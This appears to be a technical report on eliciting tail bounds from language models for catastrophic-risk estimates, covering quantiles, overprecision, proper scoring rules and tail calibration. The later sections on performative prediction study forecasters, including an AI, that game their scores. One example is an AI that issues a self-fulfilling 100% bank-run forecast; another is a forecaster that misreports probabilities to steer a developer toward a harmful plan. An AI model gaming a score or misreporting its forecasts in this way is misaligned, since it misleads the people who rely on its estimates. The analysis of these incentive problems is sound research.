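# Eliciting Reliable Tail Bounds from AI Systems for Catastrophic-Risk Estimates

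## What a tail bound is and why risk assessment needs one

A tail bound is a value, or a probability, that the truth exceeds only rarely. The tail is the far end of a probability distribution, where the extreme and unlikely outcomes lie. Insurers use upper tail bounds to decide how much capital to hold against a disastrous year, and engineers use them to decide how high to build a dam. People who assess catastrophic risks from AI now want similar bounds, for instance on the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and they increasingly ask language models to supply them. This is difficult because people and language models both tend to set their bounds too tight, and because almost all tests of their bounds cover levels between 80% and 99%, whereas work on catastrophes often needs bounds that the truth has at most a one in ten thousand chance of exceeding.

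In 1966, according to the essay *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, experts recognised that a core meltdown in a large nuclear reactor could breach its protective barriers. US regulators could no longer treat severe accidents as impossible and had to argue that they were improbable enough, which required numerical estimates. WASH-1400, a 1975 study that estimated these risks, drew intense criticism, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected part of its findings four years later. Aviation sets an even stricter standard. Failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts to once in 114,155 aircraft-years. That rate is too low to establish by flying a new aircraft and counting failures.

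### Quantiles, intervals and coverage

A quantile is the value that an uncertain quantity stays below with a stated probability. If the 95% quantile of a hospital's yearly loss to ransomware is $10 million, the loss exceeds $10 million with probability 5%. An interval has a lower value, an upper value, and a stated probability, called the nominal level, that the truth lies between them. The range from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile is an interval with a nominal level of 90%.

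Coverage is the share of questions on which the interval contained the true value. Suppose an analyst gives 90% intervals for the losses of 100 hospitals, and 62 of the true losses fall inside. Coverage is 62%, well below the nominal 90%. If 33 of the 38 misses lay above the interval, then the upper values, which the analyst offered as 95% quantiles, held for only 67 hospitals. If instead 5 misses lay above and 33 below, the upper values held for 95 hospitals, matching the stated level. Two-sided coverage is 62% in both cases, so anyone who cares about large losses has to count the misses above the interval separately.

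Good coverage is also easy to fake. The analyst could answer "between zero and a trillion dollars" for 90 hospitals, give an absurdly wrong range for the other ten, and get exactly 90% coverage. Forecasters therefore also look at sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines calibration as statistical consistency between forecasts and outcomes, while sharpness depends on the forecasts alone. It recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. For intervals, sharpness is measured by average length. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, compares this with the average length of naive forecasts based on climate records.

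A simulated weather record from the 2007 paper illustrates the difference. Each day's atmospheric state is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome varies around that state with a standard deviation of 1. To achieve 90% coverage, an expert who sees the state needs an interval 3.3 units wide, while a forecaster who knows only the long-run climate needs one 4.7 units wide.

The second forecaster has a worse fault for tail bounds than its wide forecasts. Its climate-based 95% quantile is 2.3 every day, even when the state of the atmosphere is already 2. The outcome exceeds this bound 5% of the time on average, but about 37% of the time on those days, when the danger is greatest.

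### Three requests that sound alike

Someone who asks for "a worst case" may want an upper quantile of a quantity, the probability of a rare event, or an upper bound on that probability.

To estimate a quantile, the asker fixes a probability and looks for an amount, such as the loss that next year has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The asker can also fix a rare event, such as a loss above $100 million, and estimate its probability. Both answers can be read from the same curve. Murray and colleagues, who work at the AI-risk organisation SaferAI, want their models to yield claims of the form "X% probability of >$Y" in annual cyber damages. Such a claim gives a quantile if X is chosen first and the probability of an event if Y is.

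In a real example of estimating an event probability, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The forecasters' own summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, specifies an epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% on the assumption that language models had gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Both numbers are best estimates rather than upper bounds, and by the definition of a median, at least half the experts gave answers as high or higher.

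An upper bound on a probability should come with a degree of confidence that the true probability is no higher. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) derived a bound on the yearly rate of human extinction from natural causes. If that rate, μ, is constant, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has survived at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, and they treat any higher rate as ruled out. Ruling out every rate that would have made survival less likely than one in ten gives a much tighter bound, 1 in 87,000 a year. Both bounds rest on the same evidence, so a bound means little unless its author states the degree of confidence. Neither figure is an estimate of the rate itself, which could be far lower.

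Only survivors can make this calculation, which may bias it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias. If the ability to study one's own past arises by chance, in a single step, accounting for the bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two. If that ability always takes a fixed time close to 200,000 years to arise, the survival record carries almost no information, but they reject this model as implausible because nearly all biological and cultural processes involve some contingency. A more serious limit here, which they also state, is that the argument covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over that period. It offers no similar guarantee for nuclear or biological warfare. New technologies have no long record of survival, so bounds on their risks have to rest largely on judgement.

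### A worked loss

Suppose a company's yearly loss follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a normal bell curve. The median loss is $1 million, and an expert puts the 95% quantile at $10 million. Those two numbers determine the whole distribution. The 95% quantile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is ln(10)/1.645, or about 1.40. The mean of a lognormal is its median times e^(σ²/2), here about $2.7 million. A loss of $100 million lies ln(100)/1.40, or 3.29, standard deviations above the middle, so the chance of a larger loss is about 1 in 2,000.

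Now suppose the expert was too optimistic, and the true 95% quantile is $30 million. The median stays where it was.

| | 95% quantile $10m | 95% quantile $30m |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 1.40 | 2.07 |
| Mean loss | $2.7m | $8.5m |
| Chance of a loss above $10m | 5% | 13% |
| Chance of a loss above $100m | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 77 |
| Loss with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being exceeded | about $180m | about $2.2bn |

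The error looks modest at $10 million, the level where somebody might check it. Losses above that amount occur in 13% of years, compared with the expert's estimate of 5%, and twenty years of accounts often wouldn't show which figure was right. At $100 million, the expert's probability is too low by a factor of 26.

All this assumes that losses are lognormal. The expert's 95% quantile could still be $10 million if the tail beyond it thinned out more slowly, so that a loss ten times as large was one tenth as likely. The chance of losing more than $100 million would then be 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 2,000, and the mean would be infinite. Even a correct bound at 95% therefore does little to constrain the 99.99% quantile.

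### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

A forecast can be uncertain because the outcome depends partly on chance (aleatory uncertainty) and because the forecaster lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Learning more reduces only the epistemic part. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had models guess the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and an age already reached, and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supply the true probabilities. Across these questions, even the best possible guesses would fall within the given range only 56.8% of the time, and studying the tables further would not raise that figure. A model that does not know the tables has epistemic uncertainty as well.

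In the loss example, chance variation is the spread of yearly losses along one curve, and lack of knowledge is not knowing which curve is right. Someone who thinks the two curves in the table are equally likely to be right should average 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 77, which gives about a 1 in 150 chance of a loss above $100 million. Nearly all of that chance comes from the pessimistic curve. The same person's upper bound on the chance, at 95% confidence, should be 1 in 77.

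Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty can cause an estimate to miss the tail. The experts in SaferAI's method give intervals for an average, such as the mean damage per attack. These intervals express the experts' uncertainty about that average but leave out the variation from one attack to the next. An expert who knew the first curve in the table perfectly could therefore answer "$2.7 million" with a zero-width interval, even though losses exceeded $10 million one year in twenty. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their approach probably understates total risk when losses are fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately.

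### Overprecision

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three things that psychologists have called "overconfidence". A student who believes he answered five quiz questions correctly but got only three right has overestimated his performance. A student who thinks she came top when half the class did better has overplaced herself. The third kind, overprecision, is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually test for this by asking people for 90% intervals around numerical answers, such as the length of the Nile, and these intervals contain the truth less than half the time.

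Of the three kinds of overconfidence, only overprecision bears directly on tail bounds, and it is also the most persistent. The other two can reverse, since people tend to underestimate their own scores on easy tasks and to rank themselves too low on hard ones. Changing how a question is asked alters how overprecise people are, but in the research that Moore and Healy reviewed it did not make them underprecise. In one of their examples, which is in effect a failed upper bound, 100 students are each at least 90% sure of scoring below five on a quiz, and 20 of them score above five.

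Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, trace overprecision to judges who put too much probability close to their favoured answer. A pessimistic judge can do this as easily as an optimistic one, so a cautious estimate of the typical loss doesn't prevent an underestimate of the tail. Suppose the pessimistic curve from the worked loss is the truth, and an assessor doubles the median to $2 million to be safe but sets the 95% quantile at $10 million. On a lognormal curve through those two points, the chance of a loss above $100 million is about 1 in 31,000, while the true chance is 1 in 77.

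Language models show overconfidence too. The eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested were 88% confident on average and right on 79% of questions. This result can't separate overestimation from overprecision because, as Moore and Healy argued about similar studies on people, the two are equivalent when someone states confidence in a single answer. Intervals measure overprecision more directly. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that models' 99% intervals contained the truth 65% of the time. *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) found no correlation between interval width and the requested confidence level in two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini.

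### Why assessors ask language models

Language models are appealing despite that record, mostly because expert estimates are in short supply. One of SaferAI's nine models of cyber risk covers a ransomware attack on a small firm. Its design called for up to 50 estimates from each expert, each with a best guess, an uncertainty range and a written rationale, followed by a second round after discussion. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 specialists for this work, and nine accepted. Eliciting estimates this way takes weeks or months. The full set of scenarios needs thousands of estimates, so the team also used simulated experts, which are language models answering as specialists.

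Risk assessment in older fields has taken a lot of experts' time. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that NUREG-1150, a study of five US nuclear plants, occupied several hundred experts over several years. The paper estimates that an ordinary three-round expert panel takes three to four months, while its own panels of language models take minutes.

Getting estimates faster does not make them easier to check. If a forecaster gives an attack a 2% chance of success and it fails, that failure would have been almost equally likely had the true chance been 0.2%. Nobody can observe the underlying probability, whether a person or a model estimated it. Lorenz and Fritz therefore tested their panels on related quantities with known values, such as the success rates of AI agents on published security tasks, and treated good performance on these as necessary for trusting the panels' other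 estimates.

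## What scoring rules can and cannot verify about extreme estimates

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, so that an assessor can compare forecasters or pay them for accuracy. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Proper rules exist for single quantiles, intervals, event probabilities and whole distributions, but using one is not enough to ensure honest tail bounds. The incentive to report honestly shrinks as a bound moves further into the tail, and there are some features of a tail that no proper rule can assess. The scores below are all losses, so lower is better.

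### Scores for quantiles, intervals and distributions

Pinball loss scores a single quantile. Let τ be the level (0.95, say), q the stated bound and y the outcome. The loss is

- τ × (y − q) if the outcome lies above the bound
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it lies at or below the bound

At the 95% level, the penalty is 0.95 for each $1 million by which the outcome exceeds the bound and 0.05 for each $1 million by which it falls below, a ratio of 19 to 1. At the 99.9% level, the ratio is 999 to 1.

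To see why the true quantile minimises the expected loss, suppose a forecaster raises the bound by a tiny amount d. Write F(q) for the probability that the outcome is at or below q. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome lies above the bound, and the change saves τd. With probability F(q) it lies below, and the change costs (1 − τ)d. The expected change in loss is therefore

d × [(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q))] = d × [F(q) − τ].

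Raising the bound q lowers the expected loss while F(q) is less than τ and increases it once F(q) is greater than τ. The expected loss is therefore smallest where F(q) = τ, which makes q the τ quantile by definition.

The interval score does the same for an interval with lower value l, upper value u and nominal level 1 − α. It is the width, u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval. For a 90% interval, the multiplier is 20. If an analyst gives a 90% interval of $1 million to $10 million and the loss is $12 million, the score is 9 + 20 × 2 = 49. An interval of $1 million to $15 million would have scored 14. The interval score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends, so a good lower end can mask a bad upper end, as it can with two-sided coverage.

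The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers a whole forecast distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at or below z and 0 otherwise. At each threshold z, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out, the squared gap is the Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast that the outcome will not exceed z. The CRPS is also twice the average pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1, so the tail contributes very little to it. For a correct forecast of a standard normal outcome, the levels above 99.9% supply about six millionths of the total.

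### A weak incentive at the extreme

Scoring the extreme quantile alone avoids that dilution, but the incentive to report it honestly is still weak. For a standard normal outcome, the true 99.9% quantile is 3.09, and its expected pinball loss is about 0.0034. A bound of 2.33, which the outcome exceeds ten times as often, has an expected loss of about 0.0057. If an assessor pays $1,000 per unit of loss avoided, reporting the true quantile instead of 2.33 earns about $2.35 more per question.

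On the 99% of questions where the outcome stays below 2.33, the bad bound scores slightly better because it is lower and therefore closer to the outcome. In a test of 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that no outcome exceeds 2.33, in which case the bad bound gets the better total score. The expected gap between the two bounds' scores reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,100 independent questions.

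A bound can also be too high. A bound of 5.7, which the outcome exceeds less than once in 100 million cases, has the same expected loss as the bound of 2.33. An assessor therefore needs to count exceedances too, because average loss alone can't distinguish a forecaster whose bounds are dangerously low from one whose bounds are absurdly high.

### The rule of three

Verifying a low failure rate by counting exceedances takes many cases. If a bound fails with probability p in each case, the chance that it holds in all n independent cases is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if n cases produce no exceedance, the data support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. A clean record over 300 questions supports a claimed failure rate of at most 1 in 100, while supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000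 takes about 30,000 questions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the same calculation to bound the rate of natural extinction, with years of survival in place of questions.

An accurate bound can easily fail this test. If the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the bound has only a 5% chance of having no exceedances in 30,000 cases. To have a 95% chance of passing, its failure rate would have to be about 1 in 600,000. A single exceedance raises the number of cases required to about 47,000.

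The cases also have to be independent. Thirty thousand hospitals that face the same computer worm in the same year provide far fewer than 30,000 independent cases. And the count establishes only an average failure rate across the questions. A model could set very safe bounds on river levels and reckless ones on cyberattacks. If cyberattacks made up a small part of the test, a clean overall record would be little evidence that the bounds on them were reliable.

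### Scoring tiny probabilities

Suppose the forecaster states the probability p of an event instead of a quantile. The Brier score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln p if it happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

Suppose the true probability of an event is 1 in 10,000. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for a wrong report is the squared difference between the report and the true probability. A forecaster who reports zero loses one hundred-millionth of a point per question, which is too little to notice. The penalty for a tenfold overestimate is a hundred times that for a tenfold underestimate, so a forecaster who cannot estimate the probability to within a factor of ten risks little by guessing low.

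The logarithmic score penalizes an estimate of zero more heavily, because the loss is infinite if the event happens. For estimates above zero, though, it still penalizes underestimates less than overestimates. The expected penalty for a tenfold overestimate is nearly five times that for a tenfold underestimate. Both scores are proper, so the true probability remains the best report. The asymmetry matters when an assessor has to choose between two wrong estimates.

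Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed a loss that lets the assessor set this balance. They wanted to grade methods for estimating how often a language model will produce a particular token (a word or piece of a word) when the true rate lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some of these methods return exactly zero, which makes the usual losses infinite. Their shifted-power Bregman loss, for a true probability q and an estimate p, is

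B(q | p) = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p.

The cost builds up along the path from the truth to the estimate. Each step counts for more the closer it lies to zero, and α controls how much more. The small constant ε keeps the total finite when the estimate is zero. With ε small enough to ignore, these are the relative costs of tenfold errors:

| α | Equivalent score | Cost of a tenfold underestimate : tenfold overestimate |
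|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier | 1 : 100 |
| 1 | Logarithmic, for tiny probabilities | 1 : 4.8 |
| 1.5 | | 1 : 1 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito, used in earlier work on this task | 4.8 : 1 |
| 3 | | 100 : 1 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6 for catastrophic-risk audits. Even at α = 2, with the ε they used at that setting and a true probability of one in a billion, the penalty for an estimate of zero is about 3,000, compared with 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate.

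The choice of α can determine which method scores better. Parulekar and Liu tested two methods on three small language models. One was a form of multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps, and the other was an older method that tends to overestimate. At α = 1.5, the splitting method scored better on two of the models and roughly the same on the third. At α = 2, the older method scored better because its errors were mostly overestimates, which are penalized less than underestimates. An assessor therefore has to fix α before seeing the results, based on how much harm a missed risk would cause.

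The loss has an optional setting, γ, that gives extra weight to the rarest events by weighting each case in proportion to q^(α−2−γ). Parulekar and Liu note that honest reporting remains optimal under these weights, which is true for an estimator that knows q but not for one that is unsure of it. With α = 3 and γ = 2, both within the range Parulekar and Liu suggest for catastrophic-risk audits, each case has weight 1/q. An estimator that thinks q is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million has an average belief of about 1 in 200,000, but it minimises its expected loss by reporting about 1 in 5 million. Setting γ to α − 2 makes the weights equal and removes this incentive to understate q.

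All of this requires knowing q. Parulekar and Liu got their reference values by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Even with that many inputs, the expected number of hits for the rarest tokens is only about four, so the standard error is nearly half the estimate. No such reference value exists for an engineered pandemic, so the loss can be used to grade estimation methods only on stand-in problems.

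### Tails that no proper score can separate

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that a proper score for a whole distribution need not identify the right tail, even with unlimited data. This differs from a proper score for a quantile, which will eventually identify the right quantile with unlimited data.

Let G be the true distribution and F one with a heavier tail, so that F assigns vastly more probability to extreme values than G does. Consider a forecast that mixes the two, with a small weight λ on F and the rest on G. However small λ is, the mixture behaves like F in the far tail, because G contributes almost no probability there. Yet its expected score is almost as good as that of G itself.

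The proof uses properness twice. Reporting the mixture does at least as well in expectation as reporting G when outcomes come from the mixture, and reporting F does at least as well as reporting the mixture when outcomes come from F. Since an expected score under the mixture is a weighted average of the expected scores under F and G, these two facts imply that the mixture's disadvantage when G is true is at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number. That number is the expected score a forecaster would lose by reporting G instead of F if F were true. The disadvantage therefore vanishes as λ shrinks, even though the mixture's tail is still wrong.

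In the company-loss example from the previous section, let G be the expert's lognormal curve, and let F be the alternative that matches it up to $10 million and then thins out more slowly. With λ set at one in a thousand, the mixture puts the chance of a loss above $10 billion at about 1 in 20 million. If G is correct, the chance is about 1 in 42 billion, so the mixture's estimate is about 2,000 times too high. Yet the mixture's density is at least 99.9% of G's everywhere, so its logarithmic score is never more than about 0.001 worse than G's on any question.

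In that example, the forecaster is too pessimistic. The same reasoning applies to the opposite error, which is more dangerous. Suppose the mixture is the true distribution and the forecaster reports only G, leaving out a one-in-a-thousand chance that losses follow the heavier curve. The forecaster then understates the chance of a $10 billion loss by a factor of about 2,000, but the expected logarithmic score worsens by less than 0.00002 per question.

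Asking for the tail's shape directly doesn't help either. Statisticians often summarise a tail with an index of how slowly it thins out, and a mixture always has the index of its heaviest component. Brehmer and Strokorb show that no scoring rule can guarantee that the true index is the unique best answer. Consider a mixture of two components with different indices. The expected score of each index changes linearly as the mixing weight λ rises from 0 to 1, so if each index scores best for its own component alone, the two must tie at some mixture in between. At that tie, the lighter component's index scores as well as the heavier component's, which is the correct answer.

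The theorem doesn't apply to quantiles. Pinball loss is a proper score for a 99.99% quantile, and Brehmer and Strokorb observe that practitioners often want a high quantile and use the tail index only to extrapolate to it. But a risk assessor with data only up to the 99% level still has to extrapolate to 99.99%, and good scores at the levels with data can't establish the tail's shape.

In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) largely ruled out the possibility that several scores together could catch what one score misses. They proved that if a collection of proper scores always exposed a forecast with too heavy a tail by at least a fixed margin, it would also have to penalise any forecast with too light a tail without limit, whether that forecast was nearly right or badly wrong. Such a test could not rank two imperfect forecasters, and ranking them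 is the main use of a score.

### Tail calibration as a partial answer

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly, by testing whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as the forecasts said they would. They divide the number of exceedances by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding the threshold. This ratio should approach 1 as the threshold rises, and a ratio of 3 means that extreme outcomes happened three times as often as predicted. They also check whether the amounts by which outcomes exceed the threshold match the forecasts. If they do, the outcomes above the threshold fall evenly across the forecast distribution of excesses, with a tenth of them in its top tenth. A forecast is tail calibrated if it gets both the frequency and the severity right in the limit of high thresholds.

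Both the frequency and the severity of predicted events need to be checked. A forecaster might describe the severity of floods perfectly and still predict them a hundred times too rarely, or might predict the right number of floods but expect them all to be shallow.

They tried the checks on 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts from 112 European weather stations. They compared two statistical corrections of the raw forecasts, one assuming that rainfall follows a logistic distribution and the other using a distribution designed for extremes. Both looked reliable by ordinary standards. The logistic version scored about 1% better on average CRPS, the standard score, so an assessor using that score would have chosen it. But its tails were much too light, and it failed formal tests of both frequency and severity at thresholds of 10 and 15 millimetres of rain. The other version did far better,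 though it failed the severity test at 5 and 10 millimetres. At 15 millimetres it passed the severity test and was borderline on frequency.

The 15-millimetre threshold sits at roughly the 99.5% level, so about 400 of the observations lay above it. About eight would have lain above a threshold at the 99.99% level. Tail calibration reveals errors that don't show up in overall scores, but it is still limited by the rule of three, and any conclusion about the far tail still assumes that the pattern at the highest testable threshold continues beyond it.

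A forecaster who issues the long-run climate record as the forecast every day, like the one in the previous section, also passes these checks on average. To address this, Allen and colleagues sort the cases by the information available beforehand and run the checks within each group, but this leaves even fewer extremes per group.

### Judging only the disasters that happened

The public usually starts judging forecasters after a catastrophe. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the lack of warning, and the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists only in 2015. Lerch and colleagues use the case to introduce the "forecaster's dilemma", which is that always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy if critics examine forecasts only when disaster strikes.

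They demonstrated this with a simulation. A perfect forecaster knows the current state of the system and the size of the random variation around it. An unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run distribution. An extremist knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5, which is 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome, to every prediction. The threshold in the last column is the outcome's 95% quantile.

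| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

Over all cases the extremist is by far the worst. Among the largest outcomes the extremist wins.

If an assessor multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true belief multiplied by that weight and rescaled to add up to 1. When only outcomes above some threshold count, the best report therefore puts all its probability above the threshold. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that even sorting forecasts by what happened biases the comparison, because extreme events then seem worse than even a calibrated forecaster predicted. An assessor can avoid this bias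 by sorting on the forecasts instead, for example by collecting every case where the stated risk was above 10% and counting how often the event happened.

Threshold-weighted scores emphasize extremes and stay proper. The weighted CRPS applies its weight to the thresholds z inside the integral, for example by integrating only over values above $100 million. A forecaster who gave high probability to losses above $100 million is still penalized in a year without a large loss. In the simulation, this puts the extremist back in last place but barely separates the perfect forecaster (0.018) from the unconditional one (0.019). When Lerch and colleagues tested the true distribution against a wrong one, the ordinary logarithmic score was at least as good at detecting the wrong forecast as the weighted scores. Weighting stops alarmists from winning, but it doesn't add information about the tail that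 the data lack.

### When the forecaster wants something besides the score

Every result so far assumes a forecaster who cares only about the expected score. At extreme levels, a small outside interest can outweigh the incentive to report honestly, because the reward for honesty is so small. An employee whose product ships only if the risk bound is low enough has far more at stake than $2.35 a question.

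A contest can create the same problem by itself. Suppose a hundred forecasters all believe a disaster has a 1% chance, and only the one with the best score wins a prize. If one forecaster reports zero while the others report 1%, that forecaster wins whenever the disaster doesn't happen, which they all believe is 99% likely.

A language model answering a prompt has no incentive to score well unless its developers trained it on a score. In a sense, all developers do this, because the standard training loss is a logarithmic score for predicting the next token. But that loss rewards accuracy about text, and text contains few one-in-ten-thousand forecasts whose outcomes are known. This report later discusses training models directly on the outcomes of forecasts, along with other corrections.

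### Forecasts that nobody can settle

Forecasts of human extinction have the additional problem that nobody will be left to score them if they come true. A forecaster can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen, so a forecast of zero gets the best score, whatever the forecaster believes. This is the forecaster's dilemma in reverse. A weaker form of this problem affects forecasts about the year 2100 and questions about what would have happened under a different policy.

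Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, suggest scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. The commentary *Mantic Monday 11/15* argues that this might produce accurate forecasts because, if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. In a randomised experiment by Karger and colleagues, forecasters using reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes with a proper rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with such measures, and extending them to the quality of explanations and the likely impact of ways to reduce risk.

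The experiment is encouraging, but it could measure accuracy only on questions with checkable answers. Nothing in the method forces the group towards the truth. If everyone expects everyone else to say 1 in 10,000, a forecaster who privately believes 1 in 100 does best by also saying 1 in 10,000. The score cannot detect an error that all the forecasters share. The danger is greater with language models, since copies of one model could predict each other's answers almost perfectly while all being wrong.

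### Forecasts that change the outcome

Proper scores also assume that a forecast does not affect the outcome, but risk forecasts are meant to change what people do. Consider a developer who adds a safeguard whenever the forecast risk of a serious incident exceeds 1%, where the safeguard lowers the risk from 5% to 0.1%. No forecast can be correct in this case. A forecast of 5% triggers the safeguard and is then fifty times too high, while a forecast of 0.1% does not trigger it and is fifty times too low.

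In other situations, several forecasts can be correct because the forecast affects the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the prediction and decide whether to withdraw their money. With the paper's chosen response curve, a forecast of 10% produces a 10% chance of a run, and forecasts of 60% and 90% would also be accurate if published. However, an AI that cared only about its Brier score would forecast 100%, which would frighten enough readers to push the chance of a run to 94.6%. That forecast has an expected loss of 0.054, the lowest available, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10%.

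Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score, not just the Brier score, has this problem. For each one, there are situations with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other report scores better. For yes-or-no questions, a designer who can cap the forecast's influence can choose a score that brings the best-scoring report as close to honest as desired. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also offers a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, in a model where the user can audit the forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues show that with more than two possible outcomes, the gap between the best-scoring and honest reports can't be made arbitrarily small. Their remedy therefore doesn't work for a full distribution of damages, from which one would read a tail bound.

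Asking a conditional question removes part of the difficulty. The developer can ask for the risk with and without the safeguard, and the answers "0.1%" and "5%" can both be correct whichever option it then chooses. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of climate projections under different emissions scenarios. It proves that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the condition captures every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. If publishing the 5% figure also alerts attackers, conditioning on the safeguard isn't enough.

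Even when correct answers exist, ordinary proper scores may fail to elicit them, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked against an outcome. Suppose one plan is certain to cause an incident and another has an even chance of causing one. If the forecaster reports these probabilities honestly, the developer picks the second plan and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 99% for the first plan and 100% for the second, the developer picks the first and the incident happens. The forecaster's loss is then only 0.0001, because the false forecast for the second plan is never scored.

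Boeken and colleagues show that including the decision-maker's own utility in the score can restore honesty in some decision problems, but the forecaster's reward must then depend on how much harm occurs as well as on accuracy. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. A forecaster who steers the decision toward a more predictable outcome helps its rivals as much as itself, so it gains nothing by doing so. This works only if the rivals know enough to expose a false forecast, and copies of one language model may all make the same mistake.

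## Experiments on how people set intervals

Scores give forecasters little reason to report an extreme bound honestly, so the assessor's wording of the question matters a lot. Psychologists have compared wordings since the late 1960s, mostly by asking students about quantities with known answers. Some formats produce intervals that miss the true value far less often than others. But the gains vary from study to study, and almost no experiment has tested quantiles beyond 99%.

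### Alpert and Raiffa's students

The founding experiment is in Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which circulated as a draft from 1969. They asked Harvard Business School students who knew the basics of decision analysis for five quantiles of each of ten unknown quantities. All the students gave the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, but the two extreme values they were asked for differed by group. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) report in *Calibration of Probabilities* how often the truth fell outside those extreme values.

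| Extreme values requested | Answers | Truth outside | Truth outside if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% quantiles | 880 | 46% | 2% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles | 500 | 40% | 0.2% |
| Minimum and maximum possible | 700 | 47% | |
| "Astonishingly" low and high | 700 | 38% | |

In the second group, about 200 of the 500 answers missed, compared with one expected from a calibrated group. This count includes misses at both ends. If they split evenly, about a fifth of the 99.9% quantiles were too low. Asking for an outcome ten times rarer hardly changed the result, and asking for an "astonishingly high" value, which names no probability, worked about as well as asking for the 99.9% quantile.

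The students' distributions were also too narrow in the middle. For a few students, Alpert and Raiffa ignored the stated extremes, fitted a smooth curve to the three middle quantiles and read the extreme values off the curve. These values did no better than the stated ones, so an assessor who distrusts people's extreme quantiles can't simply ask for moderate ones and extrapolate.

Alpert and Raiffa then tried feedback. They had three more groups answer ten questions, explained the results to them at length, urged them to spread their extreme quantiles, and gave them ten new questions. In two of these groups combined, the share of true values outside the 1% and 99% quantiles fell from 39% to 23%. In the third, which included students from other departments, it fell from 21% to 9%, still more than four times the 2% expected from well-calibrated answers.

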